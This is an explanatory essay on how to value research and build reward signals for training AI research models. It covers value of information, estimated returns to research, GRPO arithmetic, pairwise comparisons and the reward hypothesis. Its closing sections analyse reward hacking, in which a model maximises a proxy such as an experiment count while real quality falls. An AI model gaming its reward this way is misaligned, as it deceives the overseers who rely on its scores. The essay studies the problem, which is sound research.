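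One laboratory finds that the receptor is left-handed. The molecule is still equally likely to match or not, so the company still stays out and the finding is worth nothing to it. Knowing only the molecule's shape would also be worth nothing. If the company knows both, it can start only when they match, so the two findings together have an expected value of 0.5 × ($10 million − $6 million) = $2 million.

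*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two pieces of information complements if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable when the other is available. That definition is demanding, but the arithmetic above shows the difficulty even for a company with a single decision. If the company pays each laboratory for what its finding adds on arrival, the first to report gets nothing and the second gets $2 million. An equal split seems fairer, but it is a rule for sharing credit and does not measure what either finding contains.

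### Estimates of the return to research

Economists still publish figures for what research is worth. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. He asked which of their firms' new products and processes from 1975 to 1985 would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the previous fifteen years. The answer was about 11% of products and 9% of processes. The share of products ranged from 27% in drugs to 1% in oil. On average, these products and processes reached the market seven years after the academic finding.

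To turn this into a rate of return, Mansfield compared what the world spent on academic research in a year with the benefits that followed. The firms thought that without the research the innovations would have arrived at least nine years later. He assumed eight, and counted only the benefits of those eight years. If C is a year's spending and X the yearly benefit, the rate of return is the i for which

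C = X/(1 + i)⁷ + X/(1 + i)⁸ + … + X/(1 + i)¹⁴

He calculated an annual rate of return of 28%. At that rate, each dollar of research produces benefits of about $1.43 a year for eight years, starting seven years after it is spent.

The figure is rough. Much of it comes from assuming that users of a new product gain eight times as much as its maker earns in gross profit. Mansfield had evidence for this ratio from detailed studies of about 40 products, and he thought it conservative. Without the users' gains from new products, the return falls to 10%. He also ignored research that took more than fifteen years to be applied, so the estimate covers little of the most basic work.

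The administration of George H. W. Bush cited the 28% when it asked Congress for more money for basic research. *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return* (Webre, 1993), written for the Congressional Budget Office, found the method sensible and the true return probably high, but treated 28% as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Webre also stressed Mansfield's warning that the figure is the return on all academic research together, not on an extra dollar. The academics whom firms named as most useful already had plenty of funding. An extra dollar is more likely to go to an unknown early-career researcher, and the survey provides no estimate of the return on that person's work. Webre concluded that Congress could not use the figure to divide money among fields or projects.

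Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid asking firms about particular products by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but from then on it reaches every level of income a year late. The ratio of benefit to cost is

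(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less people value a dollar for each year they have to wait for it), and x / y is the share of national income that goes to research. With g = 1.8%, r = 5% and x / y = 2.7%, the ratio is 0.36 / 0.027, or about 13.3. A dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits.

This baseline attributes all growth to research and assumes the benefits arrive immediately. If they take ten years to arrive, the figure drops to $8.10. If companies must build new ideas into machines and buildings before the ideas are useful, and the cost of that investment is included, the figure drops to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, because official statistics miss many improvements in products and most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and think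 $10 or even $20 is plausible. The discount rate matters at least as much as these corrections. In the baseline, a rate of 1% gives $66.70 and a rate of 10% gives $6.70.

These estimates are possible because they pool research and because most of its uses have already happened. Complementary findings, duplicated work and failed projects all end up in the same total, so nobody has to decide how much one paper contributed. Arrow thought that estimating future returns from past ones was "probably all that could be hoped for" when a government decides how much to spend on research.

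Because the figures are pooled, they also can't help anyone choose between two papers. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm whose partners scored startups before investing in them. The scores barely predicted how each startup later did. If a lab gave every correct paper its model wrote the same average price, a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from comparing correct papers, because they would all get the same reward.

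### Science without prices

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists can coordinate their work without prices. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares them to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper took a share of the pieces into a separate room, few of the pieces in any share would fit together, so the helpers work in sight of one another and each watches for the openings that others create. Scientists do the same by reading each other's published results. Polanyi regards the market as a special case of this coordination, in which people adjust to prices instead of results.

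In his account, scientists still judge merit. A contribution must be plausible, original and scientifically valuable. He divides scientific value into accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject itself. He thinks the accuracy and theoretical scope of physics make up for the dullness of lifeless matter, while biology is less exact but studies more interesting things. So he expects strength on one criterion to compensate for weakness on another, but he doesn't say how much strength is needed to offset a given weakness.

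Polanyi also thinks that scientists can compare merit across distant fields. No one understands both astronomy and medicine well enough to compare them directly, but each scientist can judge some neighboring fields, and these neighborhoods overlap. He argues that agreement spreads through the overlaps until the same standards hold everywhere. He needs this conclusion because he wants grants to move from fields where they produce little merit to fields where they produce more. But small differences in standards between neighboring fields could add up to large differences between distant ones. His account explains how a community can make such comparisons without a common unit, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are accurate.

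Polanyi was much more pessimistic about steering research toward useful results. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", he wrote. When asked on a BBC program in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. Months later the first atomic bomb exploded. The anecdote is a little unfair as evidence of unpredictability, since many physicists were already building the bomb in secret. Polanyi's better example is Einstein, who could not have foreseen the bomb when he began his work because a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come first.

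Karl Popper had turned this into a general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because predicting a theory in full would mean already having it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, which depends heavily on what people come to know.

The value-of-information formula needs a list of the decisions that the information might improve, but some of those decisions can't be foreseen. When biologists found bacteria living in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, no one could have listed the decision to use an enzyme from them in the polymerase chain reaction, the method that laboratories now use to copy DNA. According to the National Academies chapter, the method needed an enzyme that stays stable at high temperatures, and the bacteria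 supplied one. A price calculated at the time of the discovery would have left out this use, however careful the rest of the calculation was.

Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a future theory in advance, but a forecaster may still estimate how often discoveries in a field find a use, much as Mansfield did for the recent past. Popper allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Some later uses can also be foreseen. Mathematicians often know which lemma would settle a famous conjecture years before anyone proves the lemma, so they can tell immediately that a proof of it is valuable. The unforeseeable part of the value is largest for results that don't answer a question anyone has asked.

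### AI benchmarks in dollars

Some AI benchmarks already report scores in money. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses 1,488 software jobs that a company posted on the freelance site Upwork and paid a total of $1 million for. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks, the model writes code that must pass automatic tests checked by professional engineers. In others, it acts as a manager choosing among freelancers' proposals, and succeeds if it picks the one the real manager picked. The model "earns" the payment for each task it gets right.

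Each price is what one company agreed to pay a person for one job. It reflects how hard the job was and how many freelancers could do it. Arrow's paradox doesn't arise, because the company described the result it wanted before anyone produced it and could test whether it got that result. Nobody had to estimate what the fix was worth to the company, though it was presumably worth at least the price.

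The prices also come from a market with little competition from AI. If a model can do a $1,000 job for a few dollars of computing, the company will soon stop offering $1,000. The earnings therefore measure how much human work a model could replace at the old prices, and would greatly overstate what it could earn once prices fell.

When the benchmark appeared in February 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000 of the $1 million. It solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part. A year later OpenAI reported 81.4% on these tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex, which leaves the stronger models of late 2026 little room to score higher.

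The *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, extends the idea to 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, worth about $144,000 in total. People judge whether a client would accept the work. The best system at the time of release completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. AI systems saturated CORE-Bench quickly, so this figure is a poor guide to how they will perform at the end of 2026.

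People can price research in the same way if they specify the result in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős offered from about $25 to $10,000 for solutions to particular problems, depending on how hard he thought they were. If nobody specified the result, an assessor can still estimate the cost of hiring people to do the same work. But this method gives the same price to a paper that closes a small gap and a paper that introduces an important new technique if each takes one researcher three months.

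## What a reward signal needs to measure

A training algorithm needs numbers that make good work more likely after training. They don't have to measure what a paper is worth in dollars. How much they do have to measure depends on the arithmetic the algorithm does with them.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems, can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed. One argued that a law about the strength of sensations is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add one sensation to another. Bermejo Barrera makes the same kind of objection in complaining that the honors on a CV "cannot be summed."

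The committee's test case was a loudness scale devised by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that to measure is to assign numbers by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. A scale's kind depends on how far its numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale records only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and changing the 10 to 1,000 would preserve the ranking. On an interval scale, the gaps between numbers also matter. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. We can therefore multiply the numbers on an interval scale by a positive constant and add another constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*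 describes the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit this way. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, so we can still multiply by a positive constant, but adding a constant would move the zero.

Stevens thought people made too much of addition in measurement. He pointed out that someone with three suitable balances could make a standard set of weights without ever putting two of them in the same pan. If he is right, the value of knowledge may be measurable even if it isn't the sum of the values of its parts.

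He also warned that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations shouldn't be used with an ordinal scale, since both depend on the size of the gaps between ranks. He admitted that psychologists calculate them anyway and often get useful results. GRPO, the algorithm used to train Faraday, calculates both from the rewards for each group of attempts.

### What GRPO does with the numbers

In GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a task get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Doubling every reward also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them either. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025)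 notes that this holds for any such shift or rescaling. GRPO therefore does not need a unit of knowledge or a zero point.

However, ranking the attempts correctly is not enough. Squaring the four rewards gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. This keeps their order but changes the advantages to +1.63, −0.27, −0.27 and −1.09. The algorithm now discourages the two middle attempts, which were neutral before. GRPO therefore treats rewards as an interval scale, so it matters whether an attempt scored 0.5 really is halfway between the best and the worst.

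Groups of two are an exception because, as Vojnovic and Yun show, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1. So two papers with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 have the same effect on the model as two with rewards of 0.7 and 0.01.

GRPO also rescales the rewards in each group separately. It never compares the reward for an attempt in genetics with the reward for an attempt in number theory, so it doesn't need a unit that the two fields share. The claim that knowledge has no unit was most defensible when applied across fields. But rescaling discards information about which differences matter. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so a trivial difference in one task can change the model as much as a large difference in another.

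*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages for rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 are then forty times as large as those for 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. Doubling every reward doubles every update, which a lab can cancel by halving the step size. But doubling the rewards for genetics alone makes genetics count twice as much. Someone using this variant therefore has to decide whether 0.1 in genetics is worth the same as 0.1 in number theory.

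The division matters even when the rewards come from a verifier that only passes or fails each attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G attempts pass, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to

√(k(G − k)) / G

and Dr. GRPO's to the square of this. With eight attempts, a task that the model passes four times gives 0.5 under GRPO, and a task it passes once gives 0.33. Under Dr. GRPO the figures are 0.25 and 0.11, so the harder task has less than half the weight of the easier one instead of about two thirds. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing under either rule. For a task that it solves 5% of the time, this happens to two thirds of all groups. The verifier's verdicts are the same in every case, but the choice of formula affects how much a model learns from a rare success.

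### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

If the gaps matter, they have to come from somewhere. Judges who are reluctant to score a paper may still be willing to say which of two papers is better, and a reward model can infer gaps from how often they agree. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of A and B. This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

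In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for research ideas in this way on 19,670 pairs. Training adjusts the model so that its rewards make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The trained model can then assign a reward to a single idea. The best version matched the recorded preference in 68% of pairs labeled by peer review and 72% of pairs labeled by citations, compared with 50% for guessing.

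Adding a constant to all the rewards does not change these probabilities, but doubling the rewards does, because a difference of 1 becomes a difference of 2 and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. The scale therefore has a unit, but it measures agreement among judges and is a poor guide to the size of a discovery. If two papers are identical except for a wrong sign in an appendix, and 99% of judges prefer the correct version, the difference in reward is about 4.6. If 60% of judges prefer a daring new theory to a solid but routine paper, the difference is only about 0.4, even if the theory turns out to be the most important discovery of the decade.

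The sources of the preferences can also hide the size of the difference between two papers. In the citation pairs that Xin and colleagues used for testing, the winner needed at least twice as many citations as the loser, adjusted for age. A paper with fifty times as many citations counted as one win, the same as a paper with twice as many.

The formula also assumes that how often judges prefer A to C follows from how often they prefer A to B and B to C. If both of those rates are 73%, the formula requires judges to prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real judges may do so more or less often.

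### Tournaments

A lab can also use the comparisons directly. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did this when they trained a model to propose research ideas, because they think it is easier to compare two ideas than to score one. Their judge, a language model called Scientific Judge, compares every idea in a group with every other. The reward is the share of its rivals that an idea beats:

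reward = number of rivals beaten / (group size − 1)

If four ideas in a clear order are each rewarded by the share of pairwise comparisons they win, they get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The rewards are the same whether the ideas' true values are 10, 3, 2 and 1 or 4, 3.5, 3 and 1. GRPO can calculate a mean and standard deviation from these rewards, but their even spacing comes from counting wins and doesn't measure how much better one idea is than another.

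Sometimes there is no clear order. Suppose a judge looks at three criteria and prefers whichever paper is ahead on at least two of them:

| Paper | Novelty | Validity | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B on novelty and impact, B beats C on novelty and validity, and C beats A on validity and impact. Each paper beats one of its two rivals, so each gets a reward of 0.5. The standard deviation of the rewards is zero, and GRPO by convention sets all the advantages to zero, so the model learns nothing from this group. That seems right when the judge's preferences are circular. A Bradley–Terry model would also give the three papers equal rewards, but it would predict a 50% chance of either paper winning in each pair, even though this judge gives the same answer every time.

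### A safe project and a risky one

Tournaments fail more seriously when the sizes of successes differ a lot. Suppose a model can choose between a safe project, which always yields a result worth 1, and a risky project, which yields a result worth 100 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise. The risky project is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, five times as much as the safe one, but it beats the safe one in only 5% of comparisons.

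A tournament reward therefore trains the model to avoid risky projects. If the judge breaks ties with a coin toss, then in a group of eight a risky project's reward is on average about 0.51 lower than a safe project's, whatever the mix of the two. The gap would be the same if a success were worth a million.

With standard GRPO, the problem mostly remains even if the judge reports the true values of 0, 1 and 100. If each group of eight has four projects of each kind, then in 81% of groups no risky project succeeds. The rewards are then four 1s and four 0s, and the advantages are +1 for the safe projects and −1 for the risky ones. In 17% of groups, exactly one risky project succeeds. It gets an advantage of about +2.6, but the three that failed get about −0.4 each, so the average for the risky projects is less than +0.4. Over all groups, the average advantage of a risky project is about −0.74.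 This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks the rare gain of 100 until it is hardly bigger than the common gap between 1 and 0.

Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a success. Vojnovic and Yun show that in the limit of very large groups, GRPO raises the expected reward, which here means choosing the risky projects. But if half the attempts are risky, the average advantage of a risky project becomes positive only at a group size somewhere between 64 and 96. Dr. GRPO favors the risky projects on average even in small groups because it doesn't rescale.

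Here quantity does matter. The lab doesn't have to know exactly how good a success would be. It has to know whether

(success − failure) / (safe result − failure) > 1 / 0.05 = 20

Comparing two gaps requires only an interval scale, not a unit. But someone has to judge the gaps while the model is being trained. A clumsy new technique might deserve a 2 or a 100, and nobody can tell which if its later uses are unforeseeable.

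Where people do have a view, we can ask them how much better one result is than another without mentioning amounts. We can ask a researcher what chance of the big result, with failure otherwise, would be as good as the safe result for certain. If she says 5%, by her own standards the big result is 20 times as far above failure as the safe one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar device to express that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. Someone who thinks so should be indifferent between a coin toss that gives A or D and one that gives B or C.

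Asking people what they would pay is another way to measure how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill (2025) proves in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only comparisons between answers can reliably find the language model people would like best. Suppose one model corrects a factual error in its answer to one question, and another improves the style of its answer to a different question. Each model wins one comparison, but the results don't show which improvement matters more. Whitfill collected 25,000 judgments of what people would pay for answers, and found that adding them to training produced better models than using comparisons alone. People can usually tell right away how useful a chatbot's answer is, but it is less clear that asking mathematicians what they would pay for a new lemma would work as well.

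### A theory and a dataset

All of these methods assume that a judge can rank any two outputs. But a judge might be unable to rank a theory that unifies two areas of biology against an enormous dataset that hundreds of laboratories will use.

It doesn't follow that the dataset and the theory are equally good. If they were, adding a few thousand records to the dataset would make it better than the theory, and the judge may well not think it does. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument, and in *The possibility of parity* (2002) she uses it to defend a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called being on a par. A more ordinary explanation is that one of the outputs is better and the judge doesn't know which. Treanor suspects that such questions seem unanswerable only because the descriptions leave out too much, which would support this explanation.

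Philosophers often call such things incommensurable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two uses of the word. Some philosophers mean that the things can be ranked, but not that we can say how much better one is than another. Others mean that the things can't even be ranked. In the weaker case, a lab can still train on comparisons, although it will then mishandle risky projects. The stronger case is a problem for any method that has to rank every output.

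John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice rules out the stronger kind by assuming completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory without this assumption. He thought completeness the most doubtful of the axioms, even as a standard for ideally rational people. Someone choosing between cocoa and a gamble on coffee or tea might prefer the cocoa when the gamble will probably give her coffee, and the gamble when it will probably give her tea, without being able to name the exact odds at which she would switch. A lab director could likewise be unable to name the chance of a breakthrough that would justify giving up a safe project.

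In Aumann's theory, we can still number the options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. But a higher number no longer means that the person prefers the option, and many different sets of numbers fit her preferences. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) represents such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One option counts as at least as good as another only if every function rates it at least as high, much as Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another only if it was at least as good for every decision.

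Suppose the theory scores 9 for explanation and 2 for usefulness as data, the dataset scores 2 and 9, and the judge would give explanation a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The theory wins by 6.9 to 4.1 at a weight of 0.7 and loses by the same margin at 0.3, so the judge has no preference. A larger dataset that scores 2 and 9.5 beats the smaller one at every weight in that range, but still loses to the theory at some of them.

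GRPO needs one number per output, so it can't use a set of utility functions. If the lab gives the theory and the dataset 0.7 each, it treats them as exactly equal. A slightly larger dataset would then get, say, 0.701, and in a group containing only that dataset and the theory, GRPO would give the dataset +1 and the theory −1. This does little harm if the judge chooses randomly in such cases, since the effects tend to cancel over many groups. A slight but steady preference for theories does more harm, because training could amplify it until the model hardly ever builds datasets.

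GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, which limits how often it has to compare different kinds of contribution, such as a theory and a dataset. For Faraday, each group consisted of attempts to reproduce the same figure. An open-ended task, such as finding out something useful about a protein, is more likely to produce both a theory and a dataset in the same group. A lab that trains on pairwise comparisons can also leave out pairs its judges can't rank.

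### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time, which he called the reward hypothesis. If he is right, a reward can in principle express anything a lab could want from its research model. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

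Four of the axioms, including completeness, come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Of the other three, transitivity excludes cycles like the one among papers A, B and C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between A and B stays the same if we give both the same chance of being replaced by C. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from completeness that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that goals can be incomparable.

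A common kind of research policy violates independence. Suppose a lab wants its papers to be as novel as possible, with no more than 10% of them wrong. Its model can write careful papers, with a novelty of 1 and no errors, or bold ones, with a novelty of 10 and a 20% chance of being wrong. The lab prefers all careful papers to all bold papers, because the bold ones break the limit. If the lab mixes each option half and half with careful papers, the first doesn't change, but the second now has an average novelty of 5.5 and an error rate of exactly 10%, so the lab prefers the second. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

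The lab could subtract a penalty from the reward of each wrong paper. If the penalty is below 45, bold papers have the higher expected reward, and the model learns to write only those. If it is above 45, the model learns to write only careful ones. At 45, both kinds have an expected reward of 1, so the reward doesn't keep the model writing half of each. To maintain that mix, the lab would have to keep watching the error rate and adjusting the penalty.

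Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, if two histories begin with the same step, that step must multiply the difference in value between their continuations by γ, a fixed factor between 0 and 1. Two lemmas that are useful only together break this rule. Proving the second is a waste of time for a model that hasn't proved the first, and very valuable for one that has, so the first step changes which continuation is better.

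A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express such a preference. But Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences satisfy the other four axioms, some reward that depends on the whole history can always express them. The reward for each step is the amount that step adds to the value of everything done so far. So a lab may still be able to reward research even though the value of knowledge isn't the sum of the values of its parts, as long as the judge sees all the parts. Faraday's judge examines the records of an entire attempt, and could in principle recognize that two results in it are valuable only together. But it scores each attempt separately, so it can't give credit for a result that is valuable only in combination with one from another attempt.

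Rewards for single steps also need a true zero. If a lab added 1 to the reward for every step, an attempt with 100 steps would gain 90 more than an attempt with 10, and the model would learn to take unnecessary steps. We can multiply the step rewards in the theorem by any positive number but can't add a constant to them, so they form a ratio scale. A reward of 7 still has no meaning by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words, which have meaning only because they refer to something. On their view, a reward refers to a preference, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

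### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than the reward hypothesis and argue that intelligence itself can be understood as a means of maximizing reward. To get as much food as it can, for example, a squirrel needs to be good at many things besides eating. Their best reason for using a single number is that it is general. One reward can include a weighted combination of several goals, a trade-off between present and future, or a taste for risk, so a method that can maximize any reward will also handle all these cases.

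In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a weighted combination can miss good compromises. Suppose one paper scores 10 for novelty and 0 for validity, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. A lab may well want the third, since the first is wrong and the second is trivial, but no weights will select it. If novelty has weight w and validity has weight 1 − w, the third paper always gets 4, and one of the other two always gets at least 5.

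This is a good argument against adding up weighted scores, but it doesn't show that the lab needs more than one number. The lab could use the lower of each paper's two scores as the reward, which would give the balanced paper 4 and the others 0. Multiplying the two scores would also rank the balanced paper first.

Vamplew and colleagues give the stronger example of lexicographic preferences, which rank things as a dictionary ranks words. A lab might rank papers by integrity first and use novelty only to break ties, so that no amount of novelty makes up for a slightly less honest paper. If both qualities can vary continuously, no single number can represent this ranking. Such preferences also violate continuity, because the lab would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of less honest work.

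With a limited number of grades, a single number can come close. If integrity has grades from 0 to 10 and novelty has grades from 0 to 100, then

reward = 101 × integrity + novelty

puts any two finished papers in the right order. It goes wrong when chance is involved, because a model would accept a 10% risk of losing one grade of integrity in return for 50 points of novelty. A larger multiplier makes such bargains rarer without ruling them out. GRPO happens to suit this kind of reward, because novelty still has its full effect in any group whose attempts all have the same integrity, however large the multiplier is.

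Vamplew and colleagues also point out that goals change. A lab that has stored separate scores for novelty, validity and integrity can combine them differently later and retrain its model without grading anything again. If it has kept only the totals, it can't tell whether a paper that scored 0.7 lost points for novelty or for integrity.

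## Substitute measures and how they are gamed

A lab that has chosen the right arithmetic must still choose what to measure. It usually has to settle for a proxy, such as citations, a benchmark result or a judge's grade. Even if a proxy normally accompanies real advances, it may stop doing so once somebody tries to raise it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about British monetary policy in 1975. People apply the law to two different problems, and optimizing a proxy is harmful in only one of them.

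The milder problem is noise. Suppose each paper's score is its quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a lab picks the highest-scoring of 100 papers, that paper's score will on average be about 3.5 above the mean, but its quality only about 1.8 above. The score overstates the winner's quality, but the winner is still much better than a typical paper. Picking from 1,000 papers would raise the winner's average quality to about 2.3 above the mean.

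The gain from picking the highest-scoring paper can disappear if some scoring errors are huge. If one paper in a hundred gets an absurdly high score by accident, the highest-scoring of 100 papers is one of these accidents 63% of the time, and is then no better or worse than an average paper. Optimizing for the score does harm only if high scores go together with low quality.

A substitute measure can rise while quality falls, even if the two normally rise together. Careful researchers may report more experiments, so the number of experiments in a paper may be a fair sign of quality when researchers aren't trying to raise it. But a model rewarded for this number can split one experiment into twenty trivial ones, which leaves it less time to design a good one.

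Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) turned this second problem into a definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the behavior of some reference system, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if a system that maximizes it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference system. The noisy judge is not hackable by this definition, since picking by its scores beats picking at random, but the count of experiments may be.

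### Proxies that are safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter how a system goes about raising it. A policy is a rule for how a system acts in each situation, and its value J under some reward is the total reward it earns on average. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

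J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Under this definition, a proxy may rate two policies equally when one is better by the true reward, as long as it never ranks the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a reward for each room.

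| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the proxy scores cleaning only the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms. In the fourth row, it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, higher than cleaning the kitchen, worth 3. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

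But this holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. In the first row, which was safe before, a robot that cleans only the attic gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets a true reward of 1.5 but a proxy reward of 0.5, so the worse robot now gets the higher proxy reward.

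Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Their theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the available policies contain an open set, which roughly means that the system can start from some policy and slightly adjust all its action probabilities in any direction. Under these assumptions, if neither reward is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all the policies in exactly the same order. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid this result, because these policies also contain an open set.

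For a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, as they would if they differed only in how often the robot cleaned the attic. In that case a proxy either agrees with the true reward about whether more cleaning is better, and gives the same ranking, or disagrees and reverses it.

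When a lab picks one of eight finished papers, it chooses from a finite list, and a pass mark is a safe proxy if no failed paper is better than a passed one. Training is closer to the case the theorem covers, since it adjusts the probabilities with which a model picks its words. But the theorem may not strictly apply to real language models. Even a model with billions of weights has far more word probabilities than weights, so training can't adjust each probability separately, and the model's possible policies may not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite policy sets without an open set sometimes allow a safe proxy and sometimes don't.

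They also warn that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find them. This includes cases where the proxy underrates an excellent policy. They give the example of a robot whose reward for washing dishes would give no credit for solving climate change, which hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to solve it while learning to wash dishes. In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), which they cite, optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapses, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe. They recommend training with learned rewards only in a controlled setting, and checking the resulting system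 separately before using it.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a version of this problem in people. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measurable tasks, the worker gives up pay by spending time on the others.

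Suppose a researcher has ten hours a week to divide between writing papers and checking results, and the value of her work is the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking. She has a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she does what the university prefers and spends five hours on each. The value is 5 × 5 = 25. Now the university offers a bonus for each paper. It can't observe the checking, so she earns most by writing for all ten hours, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, so the university does best to offer none.

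Real researchers care about getting things right, so a small bonus would probably shift their time only a little. But an employer may still do better by rewarding the measurable task less strongly than it could. Holmström and Milgrom used the example of schoolteachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on standardized test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the lesson to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but not for being considerate to other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving.

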